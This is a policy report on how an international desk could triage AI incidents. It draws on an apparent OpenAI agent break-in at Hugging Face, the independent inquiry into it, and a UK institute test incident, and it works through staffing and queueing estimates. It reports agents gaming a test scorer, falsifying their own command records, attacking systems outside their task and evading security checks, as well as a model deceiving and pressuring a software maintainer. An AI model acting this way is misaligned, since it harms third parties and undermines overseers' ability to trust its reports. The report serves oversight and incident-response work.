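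The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model it ran on. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

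For about a week after the break-in, the company with the best evidence didn't know it was involved. After Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, a triage desk could have asked every large developer to check its test runs from the previous weekend. That would have taken no special access and little expertise, and it might have identified the source a few days sooner.

More information came out in stages. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem in late July, alongside a short update from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave a conference talk on 5 August. On 26 August it released its 37-page technical report, and the outside investigators published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

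### Three investigators, six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they are unusually open about how the work went, including what went badly.

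They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the disclosure. It covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. METR took no payment but accepted computing credit, and the team used about $400,000 of it.

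OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues write that these cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

The plan was for a single two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more on request. The full record of the agents' main message board, some 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, finished on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. Two days later they proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead with the existing set because assembling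 the rest would take too long.

On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team tested how complete its transcripts were by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, it found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. On that visit, the team traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them.

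Any outside expert who relies on records chosen by a developer could copy this test. It doesn't require suspecting the developer of hiding anything, and in this case it led the company to look again.

The fuller data also changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own command records. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it saw were small experiments, and the falsification seems to have been aimed at an automated scorer rather than people. But if the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the team would have treated those records as reliable.

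The three outside experts delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too much for three people to read. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI first had to give the experts a version without the safety filters that were blocking the work, and it raised the limit on how fast they could use it tenfold over the three visits.

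The AI assistants' results were uneven. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them, though they noticed no specific lies. They still think they couldn't have done the inquiry in the time available without it.

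### What the inquiry settled

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators also corrected the first account of the motive, which OpenAI (2026) gave on 21 July: that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to their test. The transcripts suggested that the models mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. An outside expert could hardly have discovered this from OpenAI's post.

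Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then continued. The investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but none where it tried to. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but seldom about avoiding people, although the investigators aren't confident that their searches would have caught the worst examples.

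Even within the agreed scope, the team couldn't determine why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

The scope excluded much more:

- how far the security breach extended, and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face
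- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were any good
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern

A triage desk would care most about the first and last of these, because they determine how severe the event is and who else needs a warning. The inquiry was designed to explain the agents' behaviour and did that well, but it was not an independent check on the damage.

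In late July, METR had listed what an inquiry into the causes of such an incident would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises these requirements, which are compared below with what the team received.

| Access METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
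| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of the message-board activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| For deeper work, retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the scope |

METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry into the OpenAI incident was of the narrower kind, and it still took 36 days from disclosure to publication. The last ten days were spent on writing, OpenAI's comments and redactions.

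Three people for six days is a modest commitment, but the delays came largely from finding out which records existed and getting them. The number of experts seems to have been a smaller constraint. Doubling the team in the first week would have meant six people studying a selection that covered less than a third of the activity.

### Forty experts and the public record

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its own assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The UN General Assembly created this panel of 40 experts in 2025 to report on the risks and benefits of non-military AI. The assessment draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's inquiry and wider research, so its account of the events could be no more complete than those sources.

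The panel interpreted the incident by connecting it to earlier research on misalignment. It concluded that stopping these agents doesn't show that people can control more capable ones, but it didn't estimate how likely a serious loss of control is. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is probably the best argument the incident produced for an international desk. It offered options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but no recommendations.

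In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object to the whole approach, arguing that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, treating this as a technical mystery inside the model shifts blame away from the people who built and ran it. They think ordinary corporate liability gives enough reason to act without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its intentions, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context.

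Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Stopping the tests after the June alert would presumably have prevented the break-in, whatever goals the agents had.

The panel did acknowledge the company's failings. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", before turning to training as the graver concern. The brief also discusses civil liability and attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues quote that passage but complain that the rest of the brief doesn't live up to it.

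A court also does not have to choose between the two explanations, since a company can be liable for harm from a system that behaved in ways the company never intended. OpenAI itself called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop. The main disagreement is about what would have happened with better security. Tucker and colleagues can point out that the break-in would probably have failed. The panel can answer that the agents would still have tried, and that better security may not stop more capable ones. Before this incident became public, METR had documented 44 others, across several companies, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. That record makes it harder to blame one careless laboratory, but it is also consistent with carelessness across the whole industry.

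The critics' warning about the agents' reasoning applies to some findings more than others. The claim that agents wanted to understand the scorer depends heavily on what they wrote. But the finding that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack is based on their actions, so it would hold even if their reasoning meant nothing.

Another reason for the panel's emphasis, largely separate from its views on AI, is that the only independent inquiry examined the models in detail but agreed not to examine the company's response. Anyone relying on that inquiry would know far more about how the agents behaved than about how OpenAI's managers did, and would have to use OpenAI's own account of what the managers did. A secretariat that lets a developer define the scope of an inquiry may end up with the same gap in its evidence.

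In July, some of the critics had already argued, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), that the panel hadn't shown how it secures its independence. The UN answers that members serve in a personal capacity, that it doesn't review or approve their findings, and that the panel's secretariat supports the scientists without directing their work. This arrangement protects the scientists, but it also means that it isn't the permanent staff's job to judge an alert themselves when it arrives.

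### What a secretariat could have said from outside

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that outsiders had three documents on the first day, 21 July: a paper from May describing the test, Hugging Face's notice of 16 July and OpenAI's new post. These were enough to establish that the reports were credible, because Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records and OpenAI had admitted responsibility against its own interest. A secretariat could have told governments that afternoon that the attack was real, that AI agents had carried it out, and that Hugging Face had stopped it on its own systems.

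It could have said much less about severity. OpenAI's post described tighter controls but didn't mention whether the research model was still running, or whether the agents had reached anyone else. Under the severity gates, doubt about whether the model was still running might have been enough to escalate. Three days later Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was among those publicly asking OpenAI for far more detail, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. An in-house expert could have written the same questions on the first day, but only OpenAI could answer them.

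By day seven OpenAI had answered some of these questions. In its update of 28 July, it said that it had deactivated the research model and had never meant to release it. It also disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. The secretariat could then have lowered its estimate of the continuing danger and asked which services these were and which countries they were in. An expert would also have noticed that OpenAI's main reassurance, that it had found nothing else as serious, covered only its "review to date".

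On day sixty, 19 September, the secretariat would have had both long reports and could have explained in detail how the agents behaved and which warnings OpenAI had missed. It could have advised other developers to look for the same behaviour in their tests. But a list of those affected based on the public record would have left out Australia, even though OpenAI had found the Medicare breach before METR's third visit.

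## Relying on national institutes and developers

On day sixty, OpenAI and some Australian officials already knew about the Medicare breach, but nobody had made it public. A secretariat could have learned of it only from someone who had seen OpenAI's records or could demand them. Some national institutes see information that developers keep private, and some regulators can demand it. How much an international desk has to do itself depends largely on what these bodies would share and how fast.

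### What the institutes could lend

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest candidate. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers, and leading developers let it test their models before release.

The AI Security Institute also tests open-weight models, which it can do without anyone's permission. It reports that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. A duty officer can use this gap to judge who could have carried out an attack. If only the best closed model was capable of a certain kind of attack in spring, the suspects for such an attack in winter include anyone who has downloaded a good open-weight model.

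The institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can't legally compel a company to share a model, and warn that its early access has been under threat. Giving it legal powers might also have a drawback, because developers may tell a regulator less than they tell a research partner. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder.

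Early access to a model also doesn't give an institute the records of an incident. An institute that has tested a model can judge whether it could have broken into a hospital, but it needs the developer's logs to find out whether it did. The institute may also never have seen the model involved. OpenAI didn't intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so testing before release would probably have missed it.

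The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Like the British institute, it has worked through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these with its predecessor in August 2024. Its main advantage is that most of the leading developers are American. Fischer and Presta add that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. A foreign secretariat would presumably have no right to see the results.

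China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes. Other bodies hold the legal powers. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must cooperate with government inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The rules don't apply to systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they might not cover a model that escapes during internal testing.

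According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten countries besides the UK have set up similar institutes. Several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and the EU. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the network's work as developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. No member is known to have promised staff for emergencies.

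The network could probably supply experts at short notice if its members agreed on a register beforehand, as countries do for nuclear emergencies through RANET. Members would have to name the experts, test how quickly they answer the phone, and decide who pays. China wasn't a founding member, so the secretariat would need a separate arrangement for alerts about Chinese models.

An institute can lend an expert more easily than it can share the expert's access to models and test results. An expert from London may have spent a month testing the suspected model under a confidentiality agreement that forbids discussing the results with the secretariat. Unless the developer has already agreed to an exception, the expert can offer the desk excellent general knowledge but not the test results, which are more relevant.

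### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. An evaluation can include access to source code. The maximum fine, including for ignoring a request for information, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

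The AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph considers the office badly understaffed and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

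The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed on 1 June. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or thinks that a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which would put its developer under stricter rules. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

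The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of all 60 panel members, at least 31, must approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel answers, so the decision can take longer than two weeks.

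Panel members who want evidence from a developer before they vote face a similar wait. A member the Commission has put in charge of a task can request this evidence if a third of the panel (20 people) supports the request. The AI Office has two weeks to assess that request too, and the developer then needs time to reply.

A qualified alert is poorly suited to emergencies, because an expert who notices something alarming needs 30 colleagues to agree. The threshold is high because an alert can damage a company. Qualified alerts would work better for slow questions, such as whether a model already on sale gives too much help with weapons. The regulation also provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so experts who prepare an alert unprompted are apparently unpaid. An international desk should let a single on-call expert raise an alarm internally, and ask for wider agreement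 only before publishing an accusation.

### How the AI Office handled OpenAI's reports

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law covered this incident but may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether the law covered even this one, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding.

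Reporting of OpenAI's other incidents was uneven. By 7 September the Commission had a report on the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. A desk that counted only formal reports would have missed another incident, known as "RubyGems". OpenAI filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

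After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, and then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had broken containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

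No formal investigation had opened by 6 December, although some news reports described this as one. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers models that escape during tests. Officials may argue instead that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

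The AI Office asked the right questions. In July, a triage desk would have wanted a complete list of escapes from OpenAI, and the list should have included Australia. But the formal requests became public about twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, partly because the office had no power to send them before August. More than four months after the disclosure, officials were still reading the answers. Legal powers seem to make a full answer more likely, but they don't seem to make it fast.

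The office also needed people who could tell that the first set of documents was inadequate. The Future Society warns that transparency laws assume regulators have the expertise to interpret what companies disclose and the authority to act on it, but that regulators rarely have both. A secretariat with no experts of its own might have accepted OpenAI's first documents as adequate.

### When the expert has a stake

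In July 2026 the UK institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and reported that no harm resulted.

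The institute replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave outside a test.

If the maintainer had sent an alert to an international desk that weekend, the duty officer might well have called the UK institute for advice, since it knows the model and has the staff. The institute could have settled who was responsible by checking its own logs. But it couldn't have given an impartial opinion on how serious the event was or whether the test had been reckless.

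Anthropic wasn't neutral either, because it had trained the model. Its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was not self-serving, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Still, focusing on the model's character draws attention away from the test settings, and vice versa. A desk should take facts from both organisations and get its opinion on severity from a third. It should first ask any outside expert whether their employer has been testing the model.

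A developer's published evidence can mislead even when the developer's conclusion is right. In October, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

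METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A developer's statement that it has found no further incidents is only as reliable as its monitoring. A secretariat that had read only the public report would therefore have trusted such a statement too much, however expert its readers were.

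Reviewers have ties of their own. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies the panel has assessed. Sharing a donor with a company is a weaker tie than being paid by it, but readers can't account for this tie unless someone discloses it.

The EU's rules for its panel are fairly strict. Members can't be employees of a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish declarations of interest that also cover close relatives. Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a developer would go too far, because it would leave few people who know how these companies keep their logs. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators OpenAI let in after the Hugging Face attack, is on the EU panel, which later contributed questions to OpenAI. He presumably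 learned useful things during that first inquiry, but someone else should probably judge whether it was good enough.

### Three designs

A secretariat could relay messages without judging them, employ a few generalist experts who call in outside teams, or run a testing laboratory with a legal right of access to developers. The costs below are rough guesses, apart from the British budget.

| | Relay only | Generalists and outside teams | Own laboratory and rights of access |
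|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to other states | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours |
| First technical opinion | None | Hours | Hours |
| Check of the developer's account | None | Days to weeks, if the developer cooperates | Days at best; months if it resists |
| Yearly cost | $1–2 million | Several million dollars, plus outside teams | Tens of millions or more; the UK institute gets £66 million |
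| Typical failure | Spreads a wrong or misleading message | Experts are busy, biased or shut out | Lawsuits, false reassurance from tests, accidents |

The relay has a political advantage as well as a low cost. It makes no judgements about anyone, so governments that reject a world regulator might still accept it, and it could start without a treaty. If OpenAI had sent the desk a copy of its email, the relay would also have got the news about Medicare to other countries on the day the email arrived.

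But a relay would also have passed on OpenAI's mistaken assurance about credentials and the misleading phrase "security vulnerability", and left each government to interpret them. Governments with a strong institute could have asked follow-up questions. Most countries have no such institute, and they would have received a technical message at night with nobody to explain it.

With generalists on duty, someone can notice what is missing from such a message. They don't need to know a particular model well to ask whether it is still running, who else it reached, or how many test runs the company has searched. The inquiry at OpenAI suggests that a few outsiders can then learn a great deal if they get the records. But OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and this design can fail if a developer refuses. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to press that developer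 on a stranger's behalf. If the suspect is a state laboratory, its government can decline to help.

A body with its own laboratory and rights of access wouldn't depend on voluntary cooperation, and it is the only one of the three options that could check a developer's denial even if the developer objected. This is a strong argument for such a body when a disaster threatens several countries, because it would be strange to let the company under suspicion decide whether anyone may investigate.

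The laboratory would contribute less to triage than one might expect, because the urgent questions are mostly about what a system has just done, and the answers are in logs. Running the model again shows what it tends to do, which is more useful in the following weeks. In July the UK institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable at hacking than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An underfunded international laboratory might therefore clear a model that did carry out an attack. It would also be an attractive target for thieves if it held model weights, and its own tests could go wrong, as the British one did.

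The right of access matters more than the laboratory, but it is harder to get. The EU could pass its rules because companies want to sell to Europeans. An international secretariat has no market it can close to companies, so the countries with the leading developers would have to grant it the right.

Embedded evaluation, as the AI Office calls it, may become an easier form of access. Independent evaluators would work with a developer for an extended period, with access to internal models, systems and staff much like an employee's. When an alert arrived, they would already know where to find the logs. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves much open, including how long evaluators should stay, whether they should rotate, and when a company may redact their findings. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's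 staff for a year may also become reluctant to report findings that would embarrass the company.

For now, generalists with outside teams look like the best choice. The relay is too easily misled, and a laboratory would take years to set up and would answer few of the questions that come up on the first night. The generalists would still need developers to promise to answer their questions, so the terms of that promise matter at least as much as the number of experts.

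### What to agree before an alert arrives

The desk should have two unrelated sources before it names a culprit or lowers an event's severity rating. It should warn possible victims without waiting for the second source, because a needless warning usually does less harm than a late one. Sources are unrelated if each has its own data and neither answers to the other, which can be hard to tell from their names alone. Yoshua Bengio, for example, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, belongs to the EU's and sits on the UK institute's advisory board. If all three bodies endorsed a finding, the desk would have fewer than three independent opinions.

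Developers and institutes also need to agree on a format for records. Each entry should give the time with its time zone, the exact version of the model, the account or run it belonged to, the command and the network address it contacted. The sender should attach a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. It is just as important for the sender to state how many runs took place, how many the company has searched and how many it has sent, so that the desk knows what it isn't getting. Without such a statement, the investigators at OpenAI didn't learn how much was missing until their second visit.

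The EU's confidentiality rules offer a starting point. When the panel obtains a developer's documents, only the expert in charge of the task and the contributors can read them, for a limited time and a stated purpose. An emergency desk would need one large exception. It must be free to tell victims that they have been attacked, and to give other possible targets the times, network addresses and methods they need to check their own systems. Model weights, customers' data and details of unfixed flaws can stay secret. The same exception should be in developers' contracts with businesses that use their models and in the agreements that bind experts on loan from an institute.

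Deadlines should start short and ask for little. A reasonable schedule might be:

- within one hour, confirm receipt and name a technical contact
- within four hours, state whether the system is still running and who can stop it
- within 24 hours, list the organisations and countries known to be affected
- within 72 hours, send the relevant records and describe what the search covered

The secretariat should accept "We don't know yet" as an answer if the developer says when it will answer again. It probably couldn't fine a company that stayed silent, but it could tell every member state which question the company hadn't answered. That might well work faster than a fine, because national regulators would know what to ask.

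When the experts disagree, an AI desk should publish both positions, with the reasons for each and the evidence that could decide between them. The IAEA's joint statements leave out helpers that disagree, so readers may never learn that there was a dispute. The developer should get a short, fixed time to correct factual errors, but no veto. If it insists on removing something, the desk should mark the gap in the text, and the experts should say whether the missing material affects their conclusion. METR did something close to this in its review of Anthropic. It couldn't print the withheld examples, but it told readers that they had lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

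## Sizing, equipping and testing a round-the-clock desk

A developer's promise to answer within an hour helps little if nobody at the secretariat is on duty to ask the question. No AI desk has a track record yet, so the staffing figures below are illustrative and depend on a few assumptions that anyone can change.

### How many people it takes

If each person works 1,650 hours a year after leave, illness and training, keeping one seat filled for all 8,760 hours takes about 5.3 people. With three shifts a day and half an hour for each handover, the figure rises to 5.6, so the desk should plan for six people per seat.

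One officer can't know everything, so specialists have to be on call at home. An AI desk that copied the IAEA's seven on-call roles, with each person on call one week in six, would need 42 people. One week in four would cut this to 28, but each person would have to stay near a laptop for a quarter of the year. Most of them can have other jobs, as the IAEA's standby staff do.

Staffing depends on the workload. Suppose 300 alerts arrive each month and an officer spends two hours on each. Thirty of them need a proper check, which takes 20 hours each, and three become cases that take 200 hours each. Each of these three stages takes 600 hours a month, for a total of 1,800. A full-time employee works about 137 hours a month, so the work requires about 13 people.

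The duty officers would do the 600 hours of triage, and about nine specialists would do the rest of the work. Including a manager, the desk would have about 15 staff. Even if all 15 took turns on call, the secretariat would have to borrow 27 more people to fill the seven roles.

The figure of 300 alerts a month is the least certain assumption. The IAEA learned of 178 nuclear or radiological events in 2024. From 2005 to 2019 its yearly count ranged from 105 to 313, and its centre responded to between 9 and 60 of them a year, according to the IAEA. An AI desk that accepts messages from researchers, whistleblowers and AI agents might well receive 3,600 alerts a year, but it might receive only a tenth of that.

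| Illustrative month | Triage hours | Hours of checks | Hours on cases | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 alerts | 600 | 600 | 600 | 13 |
| 900 alerts, the extra ones all noise | 1,800 | 600 | 600 | 22 |
| 900 alerts, with three times the checks and cases | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 39 |
| 15 alerts, roughly the IAEA's rate in 2024 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Less than 1 |

Fifteen alerts a month wouldn't keep one person busy, but staffing one seat around the clock would still take more than five people, who would spend most nights waiting. A new desk should therefore start with officers on call and use a switchboard that someone else already staffs at night, as the IAEA does with the UN security centre in Vienna. It can add a permanent seat when night calls become so frequent that the on-call officers can't do their day jobs.

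### Queues and surges

Monthly averages make a desk look safer than it is, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. For example, one seat provides 730 hours a month, so 600 hours of triage would keep the officer busy only 82% of the time on average.

If alerts arrive at random and vary in length, and one officer takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait as *b* / (1 − *b*) × *s*, where *b* is the share of time the officer is busy and *s* is the average time per alert. With *b* at 0.82 and *s* at two hours, alerts wait more than nine hours on average before the officer starts on them. Keeping a second officer on duty at all hours would cut the average wait to about 25 minutes but add five or six salaries.

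Having the officer skim each alert on arrival and take the most urgent first is much cheaper. This works for the hospital alert but would probably have failed for OpenAI's email to Australia, because the email's wording gave a tired reader little reason to move it up the queue.

If alerts tripled to 900 a month, as could easily happen in the week after a famous incident, triage would be the first stage to fail. A single triage seat would get through 365 of them each month and leave 535 untouched. The specialists might not notice, because fewer alerts than usual would be reaching them.

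When two emergencies coincide, the desk runs out of specialists before anything else. Its thirteen staff provide about 60 hours of work a day, averaged over weekends and holidays. Triage and checks normally take 20 hours a day each. If the 200 hours of work on a case fall within five days, the case takes 40 hours a day, which the desk can manage by suspending all checks. Two such cases and the usual triage need 100 hours a day, which leaves the desk short by 40 hours a day, or five people working full days.

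Overtime might close that gap for a day or two. After that the desk needs the people on its roster, who may be busy with the same emergency at their own institutes. The nuclear register of lendable experts and equipment is sparse. Only 43 of the 129 countries in the treaty on nuclear assistance had registered anything by 2024, according to the IAEA, although the treaty obliges them to identify what they could lend.

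In both kinds of surge, the desk will be tempted to postpone checks because nobody outside is waiting for them. But the next emergency may be among the unchecked alerts. A simple safeguard is to set an age limit, perhaps three days, after which the desk must hand an unchecked alert to a national institute.

### Skills and equipment

The desk needs at least six kinds of expertise:

- security forensics, to read server logs and judge whether an AI agent or a person was at work
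- model evaluation, to judge what current and unreleased models could plausibly do
- biosecurity, to tell whether a model's answers would really help someone make a pathogen
- infrastructure, to know what a hospital or a power grid can safely do without
- languages, to question a witness by telephone
- law, to know who may share which records and which regulator might already have a report

Nearly every alert will raise questions about logs and models, so most of the nine specialists should work in forensics or evaluation. The secretariat probably can't keep a biosecurity expert busy, so that role should be filled from the roster. A lawyer is most useful before an alert, drafting the agreements that let developers send records at night. Software can translate a written alert well enough for triage, but a frightened administrator calling on a bad line needs to talk to someone who speaks their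 language.

For secure messages, the desk could copy much of the IAEA's alert website. The IAEA added a second login step and encryption for storing and sending confidential information. It also let users update an event with a short message instead of a new form, which probably makes updates faster. According to the IAEA, a mobile-friendly version was due in 2026.

The desk also needs a way to reach people when the usual channel fails. During the attacks on Iran in March 2026, the IAEA's emergency centre tried to contact the country's nuclear regulator and got no response. An AI intruder could also be reading a victim's email. The duty officer should have a printed list of alternative phone numbers, including those of each country's embassy or UN mission.

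Files from strangers may contain malicious code, so officers should open them on a computer disconnected from the rest of the network. The desk also needs enough computing power to run open-weight models itself, and authority to rent more without a tender. An inquiry like the one at OpenAI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, and an officer can't wait three months for a procurement committee to approve it.

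Safety filters can stop a developer's model from analysing an attack, as they did at OpenAI, so the secretariat should arrange unfiltered accounts with several developers in advance. Many hackers would like to steal such accounts, so the secretariat should keep them locked until an emergency and log every use.

### Letting AI sort the alerts

AI tools can group messages about the same event, pull out names and times, and search for similar cases. If they halved the time per alert from two hours to one, the desk would save about 300 hours a month, or two salaries. With a single officer on duty, the average wait would fall by much more than half, from over nine hours to about 40 minutes by the queueing formula.

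Scheduling shifts is a safer use of AI, since staff quickly notice a mistake in a rota. EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* reports that participants in Exercise Polaris II, a WHO simulation, explored AI tools for organising emergency workers.

Sorting alerts with an AI tool is riskier because the tool may run on the same model that is under suspicion. No one knows whether a model would hide evidence against itself or a closely related model, a problem that the investigators at OpenAI also faced. A suspect agent could also plant instructions in a log file, and the tool might follow them whichever model it runs on.

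It seems more likely that the developer will simply shut down the suspect model, quite rightly, and leave the desk without its sorting tool on the night when most alerts come in. To guard against this, the desk should keep an open-weight model running on its own machines and practise working without AI.

A second tool from an unrelated developer can check the first. But the two may have been trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate logs. Only a person should close an alert, whatever the tools recommend.

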